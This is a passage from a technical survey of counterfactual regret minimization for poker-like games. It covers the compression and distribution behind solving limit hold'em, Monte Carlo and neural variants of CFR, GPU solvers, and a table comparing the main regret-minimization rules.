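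Bowling and colleagues multiplied the values by a scaling factor, truncated them to integers and compressed the result. They sorted similar boards and private hands next to each other so the program could predict a value from its neighbours and store only the error. This shrank the regrets by a factor of about 13, to 10.9 terabytes on disk. In Rhode Island hold'em, a smaller game that Tammelin and colleagues used for tests, four of the eleven scaling factors they tried were too coarse to reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 rounds.

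Splitting the game after the second betting round divided the work into 110,565 subgames, one for each combination of 63 possible betting sequences and 1,755 essentially different boards. One machine handled the start of the game and 199 others shared the subgames. In each iteration, the first machine sent out the probability that each private hand reaches each subgame, and the others returned counterfactual values. These messages totalled a few gigabytes per iteration, a very small load compared with the computation.

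The run lasted 1,579 rounds, averaging 61 minutes each. It took 68.5 days and used 900 core-years. The final exploitability was 0.986 mbb/g.

Bowling and colleagues based their threshold of 1 mbb/g for calling the game "essentially solved" on a lifetime of play. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. One hand's result has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has a standard deviation of about 0.00064 big blinds. A one-sided 95% test can detect a difference of 1.64 times that, or 1.05 mbb/g. Even a perfect opponent would therefore need more than a lifetime to show reliably that the strategy is not optimal.

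The solution also bounds the value of the game. The dealer's strategy guarantees at least 87.7 mbb/g, and the other player's strategy limits the dealer to at most 89.7 mbb/g. The difference of 2.0 mbb/g is the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability.

CFR+ has a convergence proof only for its average strategy, but the published solution is the current strategy from the last round. Bowling and colleagues also computed an average, but discarded it because it was more exploitable. On the 3-by-3 game in which RM+ fails to converge, using the current strategy would have given a poor result. It was safe to use here because they measured its exploitability directly, by computing exact best responses in the full game. The proved bounds would not have helped, because the 4 × 10¹³ rounds required by the bounds in Burch's thesis would take about 4.6 billion years at 61 minutes each.

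### Monte Carlo CFR

Many game trees are too large to walk in full even once. Lanctot and colleagues introduced Monte Carlo CFR in 2009, which visits a random part of the tree in each round. It scales the payoffs so that the expected change in every regret total equals the change a full walk would produce. The 2007 poker experiments used a special case that sampled only the cards.

External sampling updates one player at a time. It samples the deal and the opponent's actions from their current probabilities, and tries all of the updating player's actions. This sampling already accounts for the outside reach probabilities, so the program does not multiply by them. Outcome sampling plays a single hand from start to finish. It also samples the updating player's actions, and divides the payoff by the probability of having drawn them.

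When both players play uniformly in Kuhn poker, player 2's exact regret for calling a bet with the King is 1/4 per round.

| Method | Change in the regret for calling | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full walk | 1/4 in every round | 0.25 | 0 |
| External sampling | 1.5 with probability 1/6, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Outcome sampling | 2 or 1, with probability 1/12 each, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

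The two sampling methods are similarly noisy here because player 2 makes only one decision. In deeper games, outcome sampling becomes much noisier. If a program draws uniformly from three actions at each of ten decisions, it has to multiply the payoff at the tenth decision by 3¹⁰ = 59,049. However, outcome sampling can learn from hands as they are played, without going back to try the alternatives.

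External sampling avoids most of the work of a full walk. In the tree with five decisions per player, it visits 3⁵ = 243 endings instead of 59,049. Lanctot and colleagues proved that it needs only a constant factor more rounds than the full walk. Libratus used Monte Carlo CFR on up to 196 machines to compute its strategy for the whole game, and CFR+ to solve endgames during play.

CFR+ does badly with sampling because its floor at zero can discard negative errors but keeps positive ones. Suppose an action's sampled regret is −1 in 99 rounds out of 100 and +49 in the other, so its average is −0.5 and the player should drop it. Under regret matching, its total falls by 0.5 per round on average. After 10,000 rounds the total is near −5,000, with a standard deviation of about 500, so the player almost never uses the action. RM+ resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, but each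 gain of 49 takes 49 rounds to wear off. The total is therefore positive in about half of all rounds, however long the run.

RM+ still has a regret bound under sampling, because the right-angle argument applies to the sampled regrets too, but it loses its practical advantage. Linear CFR, which does not reset negative regrets to zero, does work with sampling. In 2019 Martin Schmid and colleagues reduced the sampling noise by estimating the value of every action the program did not sample and correcting the estimate for the action it did sample. This reduced the variance by about three orders of magnitude and made CFR+ usable with sampling.

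### Networks that predict regrets and networks that output scores

Sampling shortens each round, but the program must still store a total for every action it might encounter. Neural networks replace this table of totals with a function that can generalise from one information set to similar ones.

Deep CFR, which Noam Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a network to predict regrets. In each round the program runs many external-sampling walks and stores the sampled regrets in a large memory. It then trains a network from scratch to predict their average, giving round t the weight t as Linear CFR does. Regret matching turns the predictions into the next strategy. Because regret matching gives the same strategy from average regrets as from total regrets, the program does not need to track how often it visited each information set, which it would need to do with Hedge.

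Neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD), by Daniel Hennes and colleagues (2020), trains a network that outputs a score s(a) for every action and plays action a with probability σ(a) proportional to exp(s(a)). The standard way to train such a network, called policy gradient, follows the slope of the expected payoff. Write adv(a) for the payoff of action a minus the average payoff of current play. The slope with respect to s(a) is then σ(a)·adv(a), so rarely used actions hardly learn. NeuRD drops the factor σ(a) and raises every score in proportion to adv(a). Since the advantages average to zero under σ, the probabilities change at the rate

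dσ(a)/dt = σ(a)·adv(a),

which is the replicator equation. With a table of scores instead of a network, NeuRD is Hedge.

The dropped factor makes a large difference when a rarely played action becomes good. Suppose an action has probability 0.001 and its payoff rises to 1, while the only alternative has a payoff of 0. Under NeuRD, the difference between the two scores grows by 1 per unit of time, so the action reaches 50% after ln 999 ≈ 6.9 units. Under policy gradient, the action's probability p grows at the rate 2p²(1 − p)², so it takes about 506 units to reach 50%. Hennes and colleagues found that NeuRD adapted faster than policy gradient on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel. DeepNash, the Stratego program, used NeuRD to train on each altered game.

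Small errors in a network's outputs can change the strategy much more under regret matching than under softmax. If the true regrets of two actions are 0.01 and −0.01 and errors reverse them, regret matching switches from one pure strategy to the other. With the same numbers as softmax scores, the probability of the first action moves only from 0.505 to 0.495. However, regret matching can give bad actions zero probability, while a softmax network always leaves some probability on them, a weakness that DeepNash had to fix late in training.

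Neither design makes the current strategy converge, which is why Deep CFR needs a second network to approximate the average strategy and DeepNash needs a reward penalty. NeuRD's link to Hedge does not by itself give CFR's guarantee in a sequential game. That guarantee requires weighting payoffs at each information set by the probability that the opponent and chance reach it, whereas sampled play also weights them by the player's own probability of reaching it.

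### CFR on graphics processors

For years the fastest general CFR programs ran on CPUs, because walking a game tree takes many small steps that depend on each other, and a GPU is fast only when it can do the same operation on a lot of data at once. Two solvers from 2026 reorganise the walk by depth. Positions at one depth depend only on those directly above or below them, so the GPU can process a whole level together.

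*Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, by Juho Kim and Tuomas Sandholm, expresses the computation for each level of the game tree as a multiplication by a sparse matrix. Their program was about 360 times slower than the C++ code in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of games, on Kuhn poker and 1.9 times slower on Leduc poker, but about 4,100 times faster on a battleship game with 52 million positions. The largest speedup over OpenSpiel's slower Python code was about 27,000 times, so the reported speedup depends heavily on the baseline.

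Li and Huang's GPU-CFR turns the game into flat arrays before the first round. It multiplies the chance probabilities into the payoffs once, and records the whole sequence of operations so the processor can replay it with a single command. The table gives milliseconds per round. Both GPU solvers ran on the same model of processor.

| Game | Positions | LiteEFG, one processor thread | Sparse-matrix solver | GPU-CFR |
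|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 54 | 0.008 | 9.1 | 0.11 |
| Leduc poker | 9,300 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 0.30 |
| Liar's dice | 294,876 | 103 | 16.5 | 0.56 |
| Poker, last two betting rounds | 433,610 | 102 | 11.9 | 0.40 |

Across eight games, GPU-CFR was 30 to 80 times faster than the sparse-matrix solver. Much of the gain comes from the flat arrays, since the same program running on eight CPU threads was also faster than the sparse-matrix solver on every game. The advantage depends on the shape of the game tree. In the Libratus endgame at the start of this section, the sparse-matrix solver was slightly faster. Almost all positions in that endgame are terminal, which leaves little for the level-by-level schedule to improve.

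These programs make each round faster but do not change how many rounds a rule needs. They also keep the whole game tree in memory. GPU-CFR uses about 570 bytes per position, so a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold around 140 million positions. That is enough for many endgames but far too few for limit hold'em, which still requires compression, sampling or neural networks.

### The main rules side by side

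The rates in the table refer to the duality gap after T rounds. An evaluation means one payoff vector for one player.

| Rule | What the user sets | Proved rate of the average | Current play | Cost per round | Where it does well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights (Hedge) | Learning rate, from payoff range and horizon | 1/√T | Circles, drifts outwards | Two evaluations, no pruning without a threshold | Matrix games with very many actions |
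| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Learning rate, from payoff range | 1/T | Converges, sometimes extremely slowly | Two evaluations | Matrix games where a guarantee matters |
| Excessive gap technique | Initial smoothing | 1/T, for current play | Is the output | Three or four evaluations | High precision on trees that fit in memory |
| CFR with regret matching | Nothing | 1/√T | Does not converge in general | One tree walk, less with pruning | Very large trees, with sampling |
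| CFR+ | Nothing | 1/√T | Often converges in tests, fails on some games | One walk per player | Large poker games without sampling |
| Discounted CFR | Three discounts, with good defaults | 1/√T | Less reliable than its average | One walk per player | Poker, games with costly mistakes |
| Predictive CFR+ | Nothing | 1/√T if simultaneous, none proved if alternating | Converges in tests if alternating | One walk per player | Battleship, Goofspiel, small games |
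| IREG-PRM+ inside CFR | Nothing | 1/T, on trees with a full-reach equilibrium | Converges on matrix games | Two evaluations, or four with a trial step | High precision without tuning |
| Monte Carlo CFR | Sampling scheme | 1/√T, with high probability | Does not converge in general | A small part of the tree | Trees too large to walk |
| Penalised games (R-NaD, magnetic mirror descent) | Penalty, learning rate, when to move the reference | Average not needed | Converges to the altered equilibrium | One walk, or sampled hands | Neural networks in very large games |
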